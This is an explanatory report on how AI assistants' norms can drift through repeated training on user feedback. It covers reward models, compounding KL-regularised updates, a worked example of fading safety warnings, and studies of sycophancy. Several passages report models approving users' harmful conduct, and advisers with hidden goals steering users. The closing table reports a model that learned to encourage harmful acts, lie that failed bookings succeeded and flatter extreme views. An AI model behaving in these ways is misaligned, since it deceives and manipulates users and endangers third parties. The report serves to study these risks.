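# Unintended value drift from continual training on user feedback

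## What does it mean for an AI system's norms to drift?

Unintended value drift is a lasting change in an AI system's norms that training causes but nobody chose. Norms here are the system's stable tendencies about what to approve, refuse, disclose, warn of or defer to. Companies rarely train an AI assistant just once. They release it, collect people's reactions, train it further on those reactions and release it again, and a popular assistant may go through this many times. Each update usually has a modest purpose, such as a friendlier tone or fewer long-winded answers. The worry is that the same training also gradually changes the assistant's norms.

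### How companies train and retrain an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before further training, answers George W. Bush and then rambles through Jeb Bush, John McCain, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training (called post-training), names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

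Post-training uses both examples and rewards. For the first, people or existing models write good answers to a wide range of requests, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it tends to produce similar answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes how the second works. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely. These ratings are called reward signals. OpenAI uses several at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts shapes the assistant's behavior.

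People cannot rate millions of answers by hand, so companies train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, use a standard formula for this. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores imply a probability that a person would pick answer A over answer B:

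P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is about 73%, and by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they match the choices people made, and the reward model can then score answers that no person has seen. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice. If people prefer A because it is shorter, and it is shorter because it lacks a warning, then lacking a warning can raise an answer's score. Engineers know about this problem in general. Nie and colleagues filter their comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model does not base its scores on either, but such a filter only covers features that somebody thought to list.

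Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what people want, so training usually restrains how much the model changes. The common method is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of an earlier version, the reference model.

Users' reactions can enter training as explicit ratings or as engagement signals. An explicit rating is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. An engagement signal is something users do for their own reasons that a company treats as a judgment of the answer. For example, Meta's engineers recorded whether a user sent another message within ten minutes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, tracks whether its model's edits stay in the user's code. Engagement signals are easy to misread, since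 a user may send another message because the answer delighted them or because it was useless and they have to ask again.

Companies can train reward models on such reactions directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), also from Meta, describes one that predicts whether an answer will receive a "Love" reaction. Training a chat model on that prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, raised Love reactions by 28% in live tests. Nie and colleagues relied less on users. They found user signals noisy and kept the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward, using only two user signals, the thumbs up and the continued chat, to pick out training examples. That limits how much of any change in those characters can be attributed to users, though the annotators also ranked answers by how engaging they were.

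A round is one cycle of deploying a model, collecting feedback, retraining and deploying again, and a checkpoint is the saved state of a model at any point in its training. Rounds vary widely in length. Meta's team went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, the last eight of which were released to the public. At Cursor a round takes about five hours. The company serves a checkpoint, turns billions of tokens (fragments of words) from user sessions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs its test suites and deploys the result if nothing has become significantly worse. Companies also check new versions with an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Meta's tests ran for seven days each and measured engagement.

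### An assistant that stops warning

In a hypothetical case, a man wants to sell a car whose brakes he knows are failing, and he asks an assistant for an advertisement that plays up the new tyres. The assistant writes it, and warns him that selling the car without mentioning the brakes could get the buyer killed. At release, the assistant omits this kind of warning from 5% of its answers to people whose plans would harm someone else.

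Now suppose that users like the answer slightly better without the warning, because they came for an advertisement. The buyer might feel differently but isn't in the conversation and will never rate it. As the company repeatedly retrains on ratings and return visits, the system omits the warning more and more often until it rarely appears, even though no one at the company ever proposed dropping it.

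A change in an AI system counts as unintended drift if it affects the system's norms and not only its style or skill, if training on feedback caused it, and if nobody chose it as a change in norms.

Changes in style are the easiest to mistake for changes in norms. If the assistant cuts its warning from a paragraph to a sentence, only the style has changed, because the seller still learns that the brakes could kill somebody. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a change in style. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit also spread to answers where the personality was switched off. The episode is good evidence that training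 can bring changes nobody chose into products. But mentioning goblins in metaphors has no bearing on what people may do or deserve to know. The reward also came from personality training, and there is no sign that user ratings caused the habit.

Loss of skill can also look like a change of norm. An assistant that no longer understands what failing brakes do will omit the warning. A rough check is to ask it directly whether the plan could hurt anyone. If it answers correctly but still writes the advertisement without mentioning the brakes, it has lost the norm rather than the skill.

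This report covers only drift caused by training on user feedback, so its subject is narrower than that of some related work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) covers any change in a model's stable tendencies, including changes that follow when a business trains a model for a specialised task. The cause of drift can be hard to establish because companies bundle changes together. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for instance, combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with several other changes.

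The words "under that description" matter because people at the company do make deliberate choices, such as training on ratings and launching updates. Somebody may even approve an update whose stated purpose is to cut needless caveats. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant in roughly those terms, and add that it reflects user feedback. Nothing in the notes suggests that the update removed warnings about harm to other people. But a warning about brakes is also a caveat, and a team that approves "fewer unnecessary caveats" has not approved "stops telling sellers that their buyers may die", even if one update brings both.

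### Changes that look like drift

If the company's dashboard showed omissions rising from 5% to 11%, that alone would not establish drift, because the rise could have several different causes.

In one of them, the company has changed its policy. Managers decide that the warnings are preachy, write a rule against them and train the model to follow it. OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and announces revisions with dates. The rules can openly favour fewer moral asides. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, an answer that dwells on the ethics of the venture is a violation. People who think such a policy is wrong know who made it and can argue with them.

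The change may instead be confined to one conversation. If the seller tells the assistant to stop lecturing him, it leaves out warnings for the rest of the chat, but the next seller still gets them in a new chat. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, changes a model's weights, while learning from the text of a conversation does not.

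A fault in the software that delivers answers can also change an assistant's behavior. If a bug cuts off the ends of long answers, where this assistant puts its warnings, engineers can restore the warnings by fixing the bug, without retraining the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes real faults in the service behind its assistant, Claude. One sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. At first the company could hardly distinguish users' complaints from normal variation in feedback. Instructions added around the model can have similar effects without changing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code's answers less wordy by adding a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. In combination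 with other prompt changes, the line unintentionally made the coding worse, and the company withdrew it four days later.

The last possibility is that the overall rate changes because users ask about different things, while the system stays the same. Suppose the assistant omits the warning in 2% of relevant answers about selling things and in 20% of those about family quarrels. At release, five-sixths of relevant requests concern sales and one-sixth concern family quarrels, so the overall omission rate is 5%. A year later the two topics are equally common, and the overall rate is 11%. OpenAI described a shift in use of this kind in 2025, when it said people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

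These histories can overlap. If family quarrels become half of the traffic, they also supply much of the feedback for the next round of training, so a change in the users may lead to a change in the model.

### Norms without an inner life

An AI system's norms can be understood as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Kaplan calls these tendencies a model's "disposition". An observer can measure them from outside, so the word "norms" need not imply that the system has more of a mind than anyone has shown.

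*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It uses the bolder word "values" and treats these as hidden positions behind a model's answers, but it measures the answers themselves. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models at successive checkpoints, collected five answers to each question, and had another model, GPT-4o, estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time. A model's value on a topic is its average probability of taking each stance, and drift is the later average minus the earlier one. In one model trained on records of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. The same subtraction works for the warning example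 and requires no assumptions about machine minds. If omissions go from 5% to 30% on a fixed set of requests, the drift is 0.25.

A tendency does depend on conditions, though. Kaplan deliberately trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on sound advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With the reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share grew. So anyone describing a system's norms has to specify the settings under which they hold.

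A norm is a standard that one can live up to or fail, whereas a tendency may well be only a regularity for the system itself. The difference is smaller for the people around the system. Bank software that holds suspicious transfers for a day has no opinion about fraud, but the delay works as a rule for everyone who sends money through it, and customers would have reason to care if the software stopped doing this.

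The warning example leaves two questions. The first is whether anyone can judge such a change legitimate or illegitimate. A change is legitimate if somebody made it rightfully, whether or not the result is good, and people usually settle this by looking at who decided and with what authority. Here there may be no decision. OpenAI says that when training inadvertently teaches behaviour at odds with the Model Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and then adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Adjusting the Spec would turn an accident into a policy after the fact, and it is not obvious that this makes the accident rightful. The second question is how anyone could notice the change when no one planned it and the people it harms are not the ones giving the ratings.

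## How do small rewards add up over repeated training?

In the warning example, users only slightly prefer answers without the warning, but after many updates the warning has almost disappeared. Whether a slight preference can have this effect depends on how training turns scores into probabilities and on which earlier model is the baseline for measuring changes in each round.

### One round, step by step

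Each round begins with users reacting to the current model's answers. Because users slightly prefer advertisements that don't mention the brakes, the reward model trained on those reactions scores those advertisements slightly higher. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the company deploys the updated model.

The training step looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

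The number β (beta) sets how strongly a model is penalised during training for moving away from the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a smaller β weakens this penalty, so training can pursue reward more aggressively.

The best trade-off has a simple form. Making an answer more likely than it was in the reference model costs β times the logarithm of the increase. If one answer's reward minus this cost were higher than another's, training could still gain by moving probability towards it. At the optimum, then, reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) is the same for every answer, which rearranges to

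new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

"Old" refers to the reference model, and ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they sum to one.

At release, 5% of answers omit the warning, so the odds of omission are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Suppose that omitting it earns 0.3β more reward. One round of training then multiplies the odds by exp(0.3), or about 1.35, which brings them to 0.071 and raises the omission rate from 5% to 6.6%.

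A very weak preference can produce an advantage of 0.3β. If β is 1, the advantage is 0.3 points, which under the reward model's formula means a 57% chance that a user picks the answer without the warning. If β is 0.1, the advantage is 0.03 points, and only about 51 users in 100 need to prefer that answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same formula and prove that this kind of training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs exactly when answers that agree have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than answers that correct the user. Training amplifies a bias toward agreement that the reward model has already learned from people's preferences.

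To see how common such a tilt is, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of answers per prompt increased, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that a tilt in the scores predicts the direction of the change, but the experiment covered only mistaken beliefs about facts, not warnings on behalf of a third person.

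### Many rounds

What happens in the next round depends on the reference model. Suppose the company replaces it each time with the latest model. The second round then starts from odds that the first has already multiplied by 1.35, and multiplies them by 1.35 again. In general, the exponents add:

probability after K rounds ∝ original probability × exp(K × reward / β)

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves this and notes that K such rounds have the same optimum as one round with the penalty cut to β/K. The paper studies tasks where software can check the answer, so compounding helps by making rare correct answers common. By the same algebra, rare omissions would also become common if they were rewarded.

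If the company instead keeps the release version as its reference, the omission rate stays at 6.6% however often it retrains. The penalty always measures the full distance from the release version, so every round has the same optimum. This holds even if each round starts from the latest weights.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes a compromise in which the reference blends the original model with the latest one. If the original has a weight of 10%, each round removes a tenth of the shift so far (measured in the logarithm of the odds) and then adds the usual 0.3. The shift therefore levels off at 3, an omission rate of 51%. With equal weights, it levels off at 0.6, an omission rate of 8.8%.

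The share of answers that omit the warning then develops as follows:

| Rounds | Reference is the latest model | Reference is 90% latest, 10% original | Reference is the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 15% | 13% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 51% | 27% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 96% | 42% | 6.6% |

When each round uses the latest model as its reference, the omission rate rises by 1.6 percentage points in the first round and by 7.5 in the tenth, even though users' preference is no stronger. Each round multiplies the odds of an omission by the same factor, which changes the percentage most when it is near 50%. A test that compares each version with the previous one is therefore most likely to miss the change in the early rounds, when it would be easiest to correct.

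Despite these numbers, engineers have reasons to replace the original reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a basic form of reward training can stall when the reference is fixed. The penalty for moving away from a fixed reference has to be weak if the model is to improve much, but a weak penalty allows the probability of the very best answers to collapse even while average reward rises. Training may then need exponentially many steps to recover. Replacing the reference permits a strong penalty and small, safe steps that still add up to a large change. Huang and colleagues name ProRL and DeepSeek's training methods as examples. These replacements can happen within a single training run, so changes can compound before the next deployment.

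*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which replacing the reference gave better results than keeping it and lowering β each round, although the two methods have the same optimum if every earlier round reached its own. This equivalence also means that a fixed reference limits drift only for a given β. A company that keeps the release version as its reference but cuts β to a twentieth allows the same 96%.

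The choice of reference model affects both how much a model can improve and how far its norms can move, but engineers normally discuss only the improvement. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), for instance, treats the choice as an adjustable setting, where a fixed reference keeps the search near the original model and one updated every round allows it to move further away as changes accumulate.

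### What the calculation leaves out

The figures of 15%, 51% and 96% are based on the assumptions that every round reaches its optimum and that the advantage of omission never changes, neither of which is likely to hold exactly.

Training usually stops before the optimum, and the standard algorithms only approximate it. If each round moves the model half of the distance to the optimum, again measured in log odds, twenty rounds have the same effect as ten full ones, and the omission rate reaches 51%. The number of rounds alone is therefore a poor measure of drift. Cursor, with its five-hour rounds, could complete twenty in about four days, but each one presumably changes the model much less than the weeks of work behind a new version at Meta.

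When the KL penalty's coefficient, β, is tiny, the penalty does very little, and how far the model changes depends mainly on how early training stops. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a β of 0.0001. At that value, an advantage of 0.03 points gives an exponent of 300, and a single round that reached its optimum would eliminate practically every warning.

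The advantage can also change, because it is the net result of several reward signals that companies combine. If responses with the warning earn 0.3β more from a safety reward, this cancels the users' preference and the omission rate stays the same. If they earn more than that, omissions become rarer with every round, and compounding benefits the buyer. The drift in the example occurs only if no other signal cancels or outweighs the users' preference, which is most plausible for behavior that nobody thought to reward.

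The calculation also gives all answers without a warning the same score. Shapira and colleagues show that this matters because exponential weighting favours the highest scores, so a few outstanding answers can reverse the direction of a change. Suppose that every answer with the warning scores 0. Of the answers without it, nine in ten are clumsy and score −0.1β, while one in ten is excellent and scores 0.3β. Omitting the warning lowers the average score, so with a moving reference the omission rate falls from 5% to 4.6% over the first three rounds. But each round also makes the clumsy answers rarer and the excellent ones more common. The omission rate is back at about 5% after five rounds, and it reaches 11% after ten and 68% after twenty. A team that checked only the first three versions would have concluded that the warning was becoming more common.

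This kind of training also requires that the model already show the behavior at least occasionally. If a model never omits the warning, no reward can make it start, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. A low starting rate only delays the change. If the assistant omitted the warning once in a thousand answers instead of once in twenty, it would take 23 rounds instead of 10 to reach 50%.

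The formula treats each request separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on car advertisements may therefore change what the model writes about family arguments, and the formula can't predict by how much.

None of this removes the basic mechanism, but it means the numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing an unwanted behavior. It is a penalty just large enough to cancel the behavior's advantage. In the simple warning example, this means subtracting 0.3β from the score of every answer that omits the warning. But this requires a reliable detector of omitted warnings, and a company that had built one would already know that omitted warnings were a problem.

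### How a shift reaches the next model

A shift can survive from one version to the next through the model's weights, through reused model outputs and through retrained reward models.

Small rewards add up most directly through the model's weights. If each round continues from the latest model, it keeps the changes made in the last round. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds with a small language model. They replaced the human raters with a larger reward model to compare what training rewarded with what the "raters" preferred. When they continued from the latest model each time, its distance from the original compounded. Some models also over-optimised, earning high scores from the reward model used in training with answers that the simulated raters rated poorly. Later rounds did not repair this, and the average rating never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The most robust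 method was to restart every round from the same early checkpoint, using all the preference data collected so far.

Drift can build up even if every version starts from the same base model and receives no reward training, because restarting discards the changed weights but not the data. The company often has the current model write several answers to a request, keeps the best ones, and uses them as training examples for the next version. Suppose each example is the answer users preferred out of two, and they pick the one without the warning 57% of the time when only one includes it. If 5% of the model's answers omit the warning at release, 5.7% of the preferred answers will omit it. A fresh model that learns to imitate those answers will also omit it 5.7% of the time, and users will then choose between that model's answers in the next round. The rate reaches 18% after ten rounds and 48% after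 twenty.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when people select among a model's outputs and the selected ones train its successor, average reward rises with each generation and the variation in reward collapses. Selection is therefore a form of preference training, even if nobody calls it that. OpenAI's creature words are an example of the data that can feed this process. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which never launched with the "Nerdy" personality.

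The same paper shows that mixing in real data at every step stabilises the process. In the two-answer example, if half the training examples always come from a fixed set in which 5% omit the warning, the omission rate settles at 5.8%. The fixed examples limit drift, as a fixed reference model does.

Drift in a model's wording is a useful analogy for drift in its values. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study models that write out their reasoning before they answer and are rewarded only for correct answers. They prove that the language of the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from ordinary human language under such training, while training on a fixed set of examples limits how far it can move. Their proof of this limit assumes a fixed source of examples, but if each version of a model writes the examples for the next, the source changes too.

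Retrained reward models can also carry a shift forward, even if the company restarts from the original model. If users' preferences haven't changed, a new reward model reproduces the old advantage and the omission rate is 6.6% again. The rate grows only if the new comparisons differ from the old ones. Suppose users have got used to advertisements without warnings, and with β at 1 they now pick the omission 82% of the time instead of 57%. The advantage has risen to 1.5 points, and a single round takes the original model from 5% to 19%, the same as five ordinary rounds. The restarted model's weights contain no trace of its predecessors, but the reward model has learned from users whom those predecessors influenced.

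New comparisons can also stop providing evidence of how people value the warning. A reward model can learn this only from pairs in which one answer includes the warning and the other omits it. Such pairs make up half of all randomly drawn pairs when half of all answers omit the warning, but only about 2% when 99% omit it. If people's views changed at that point, the reward model would have little evidence of the change.

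Companies can combine these routes. Meta started training its 15 character models from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint, but Nie and colleagues report that it rebuilt its set of high-scoring model answers from recent traffic for each update and refreshed its preference data. Restarting from a fixed checkpoint therefore leaves two of the routes open, though the design doesn't show whether any norm shifted through them.

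Wolf and colleagues also found that over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, because fresh comparisons corrected the reward model's errors. Most of the gain came within three rounds. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the improvement was in how closely the reward model matched the raters. In the warning example, users really do prefer the advertisement without the warning, so a more accurate reward model would pass on that preference more faithfully, and the buyer of the car would be no better off.

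### Feedback that changes the people who give it

The calculations so far mostly treat users as a fixed group with fixed tastes. In a real product, each version affects who gives the next round of feedback and what they expect. Wolf and colleagues relate repeated training to earlier research on such feedback loops, including *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo and colleagues (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

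The simplest change is that dissatisfied users leave. Suppose β is 1 and users choose the omission 57% of the time because 57% of them always prefer it and 43% always prefer the warning. As warnings become rarer, a third of the users who want them stop using the assistant. Although nobody has changed their mind, 67% of the remaining users now prefer the omission, and its advantage rises from 0.3 points to 0.7. A round that would have raised the omission rate from 15% to 19% raises it to 26% instead. The average rating may well improve, because the users who would have complained have left.

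Users who stay with an assistant may adapt to it, because people judge an answer partly against what they are used to. Someone who has never used the assistant might regard a remark about the brakes in a car advertisement as a sensible precaution. A car dealer who has already received fifty advertisements from it with no mention of safety may take the same remark as an accusation and give it a thumbs down. Identical ratings from different years therefore don't necessarily mean the same thing. This effect is plausible but has not been measured, and it could be weak for missing warnings, which users rarely notice.

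Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this kind of adaptation mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users choose among several outputs, the chosen outputs train the next version, and users' tastes then move some way towards what that version typically produces. If training uses only the chosen outputs, the system has many possible end points, in each of which the model produces a single kind of output that users have come to prefer. An output that starts with a large enough lead, both in frequency and in users' tastes, will eventually take over completely, which Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in".

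In their model, adaptation can first help and later hurt the warning in the earlier example. At release, 95% of relevant answers contain the warning. If people come to like what they see most often, adaptation initially protects the warning, and omissions have to spread through their own small advantage. Once omissions are common, adaptation favors them and works against any attempt to restore the warning. The timing of a correction would then matter, because the same users who might have accepted the warning in the fourth round could reject it in the twentieth.

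This argument depends heavily on the assumption that users' tastes move towards the model's output. Wei and colleagues support it with studies of writing assistants, including one in which a biased assistant shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about. Their own experiments, with image generators and the small language model GPT-2, test how the mathematical system behaves and don't show that users of a deployed assistant adapt in this way.

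They also find that fixed reference data can prevent lock-in. If a large enough share of every round's training data comes from a source that doesn't change, the system reaches the same end point from any start, even though users' tastes continue to adapt. That end point depends on what the fixed data contains. To preserve the warning, the data would have to include plenty of answers that warn people about harm to others, and the company would have to keep using those answers in every round while its users' ratings favoured leaving the warnings out.

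## What do user ratings reward, and what do models trained on them learn?

The calculations so far assumed that users slightly prefer an advertisement without the warning. The closest evidence on this is about assistants that approve of what users have done to other people.

### What people want from an adviser

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined sycophancy about people's conduct and self-image. An assistant can be sycophantic in this way even when it contradicts the user. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still approves of them.

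The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven whose weights anyone can download. Another model classified the answers. The endorsement rate is the share of explicit approvals among answers that explicitly approved or disapproved.

| Requests | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
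|---|---|---|---|
| General questions asking for advice | 3,027 | 39% | "48% higher" than people |
| Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The second row has a zero because the researchers used only posts where the forum had decided against the author. The 48% in the first row could mean that the models endorsed about 58% of users' actions, if it is a relative difference, or 87%, if it is in percentage points. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the human answers to general questions came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Those writers had an audience to please, and a friend talking in private might have been kinder. The models are also old by now, and newer ones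 may behave differently. This matters less for the second half of the study, which tested how people respond.

The study consisted of three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where outsiders had found them at fault, and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the outsiders. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with either an approving or a disapproving model.

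A single reply or conversation affected people's judgment. Those who received approval rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing, respectively, to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

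Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some described the approving model as "objective" or "fair". Participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who believed a human had, but it influenced them just as much.

These figures compare ratings by different people, whereas the reward model's formula uses the probability that one person picks one answer over another. The ratings still allow a rough estimate of that probability. In the conversations about real conflicts, the approving model scored 0.46 points higher on a seven-point quality scale, and the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the approving model is higher than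 a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time, which is close to the 57% in the warning example.

The comparison is imperfect because the disapproving model told people they were wrong, while the assistant in the warning example writes the advertisement whether or not it adds a warning about the brakes. A seller might mind that warning much less than being told he is wrong. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so a seller who gets the advertisement with no comment on the brakes may conclude that his plan is fine.

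### How users rate real conversations

Ratings of a deployed assistant show a similar preference. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, an assistant might confirm that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them, declare a partner a narcissist, or write a breakup message that the user sends word for word. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind.

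The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across topics.

The ratings differed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average if users had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs. These conversations often included regret, as when someone had sent a message drafted by Claude and then felt that "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average if users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still believed it. Ratings can therefore penalise bad advice only if users recognise it as bad before they rate.

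This evidence is observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who come for reassurance may give higher ratings whatever the answer. The researchers also screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so a seller who openly wanted to hide faulty brakes would probably not appear in the data.

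Users' preferences also don't pass into training unchanged. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select among the answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The prompts were artificial and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect. Still, the result shows that users can rate a behaviour highly while a company's reward model scores it about the same as the alternatives. That wouldn't protect the warning, though, because any other signal that slightly favoured omissions would push the model towards leaving it out.

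### Whose judgment the feedback leaves out

Even if the car's buyer uses the same assistant, he rates only his own conversations, not the one that put him in danger.

Users often discuss other people in the conversations they rate. In Anthropic's data, Claude was most likely to distort beliefs about what third parties were thinking or feeling, and the moral verdicts were most often about people in users' lives. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approving replies were less likely than disapproving ones to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This may partly explain why participants became less willing to apologise.

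Ratings from both sides of a dispute don't necessarily correct sycophancy. *When the market asks no price* reports a result from ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy, in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. If two neighbours argue about a fence and each asks the assistant who is right, it may agree with both, and both may give a thumbs up. The company then has two positive ratings that don't show that the answers contradict each other.

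Most users who could rate an answer don't, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 1,000 sellers read the warning about brakes. Twenty find it preachy and press thumbs down, five are grateful and press thumbs up, and the other 975 don't object and don't rate it. Then 80% of the ratings are negative, although only 2% of the sellers objected. Sharma and colleagues caution that rated conversations differ from Claude's general traffic and may contain more problematic ones. The mix may also change over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback even if nothing about those conversations has changed.

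Engagement signals also cover people who never rate an answer, but they too may favour harmful answers. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues, who found that conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. Endorsement might keep people talking, or people with strong delusions might both write more and attract more endorsements. In either case, a reward model that predicts from the text whether a chat will continue could learn the association.

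People who stop using an assistant provide even less information. A man who quits because an advertisement it wrote for his car got him sued produces the same record as one who quits because he has sold his car. An A/B test can show that more people leave under a new version, but only if they leave before the test ends, and Meta's tests of its characters lasted seven days.

The seller may also change his mind. He likes the advertisement on the day he posts it. A month later, the buyer has crashed, a lawyer has written, and the seller wishes somebody had told him to mention the brakes, but his thumbs up is still in the training data. Feedback given within minutes cannot show whether advice helps in the long term or only feels good at the time. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of longer-term AI use, neither of which found a discernible lasting benefit to well-being.

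Finally, people can't rate what they don't know about. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The seller is in a similar position once the warning is gone. He has no other version of the advertisement to compare, and if he hadn't already thought about the buyer's safety, nothing in the answer will prompt him to.

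### What models learned from simulated users

Preferences for approval matter here only if training turns them into lasting behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, other language models predicted how those users would rate it, and the researchers trained it on the most positive and most negative conversations. The training method learned from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without needing paired comparisons. The next round used the updated model.

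| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use, theft or violence | Encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the harms, which made users more likely to take it |
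| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

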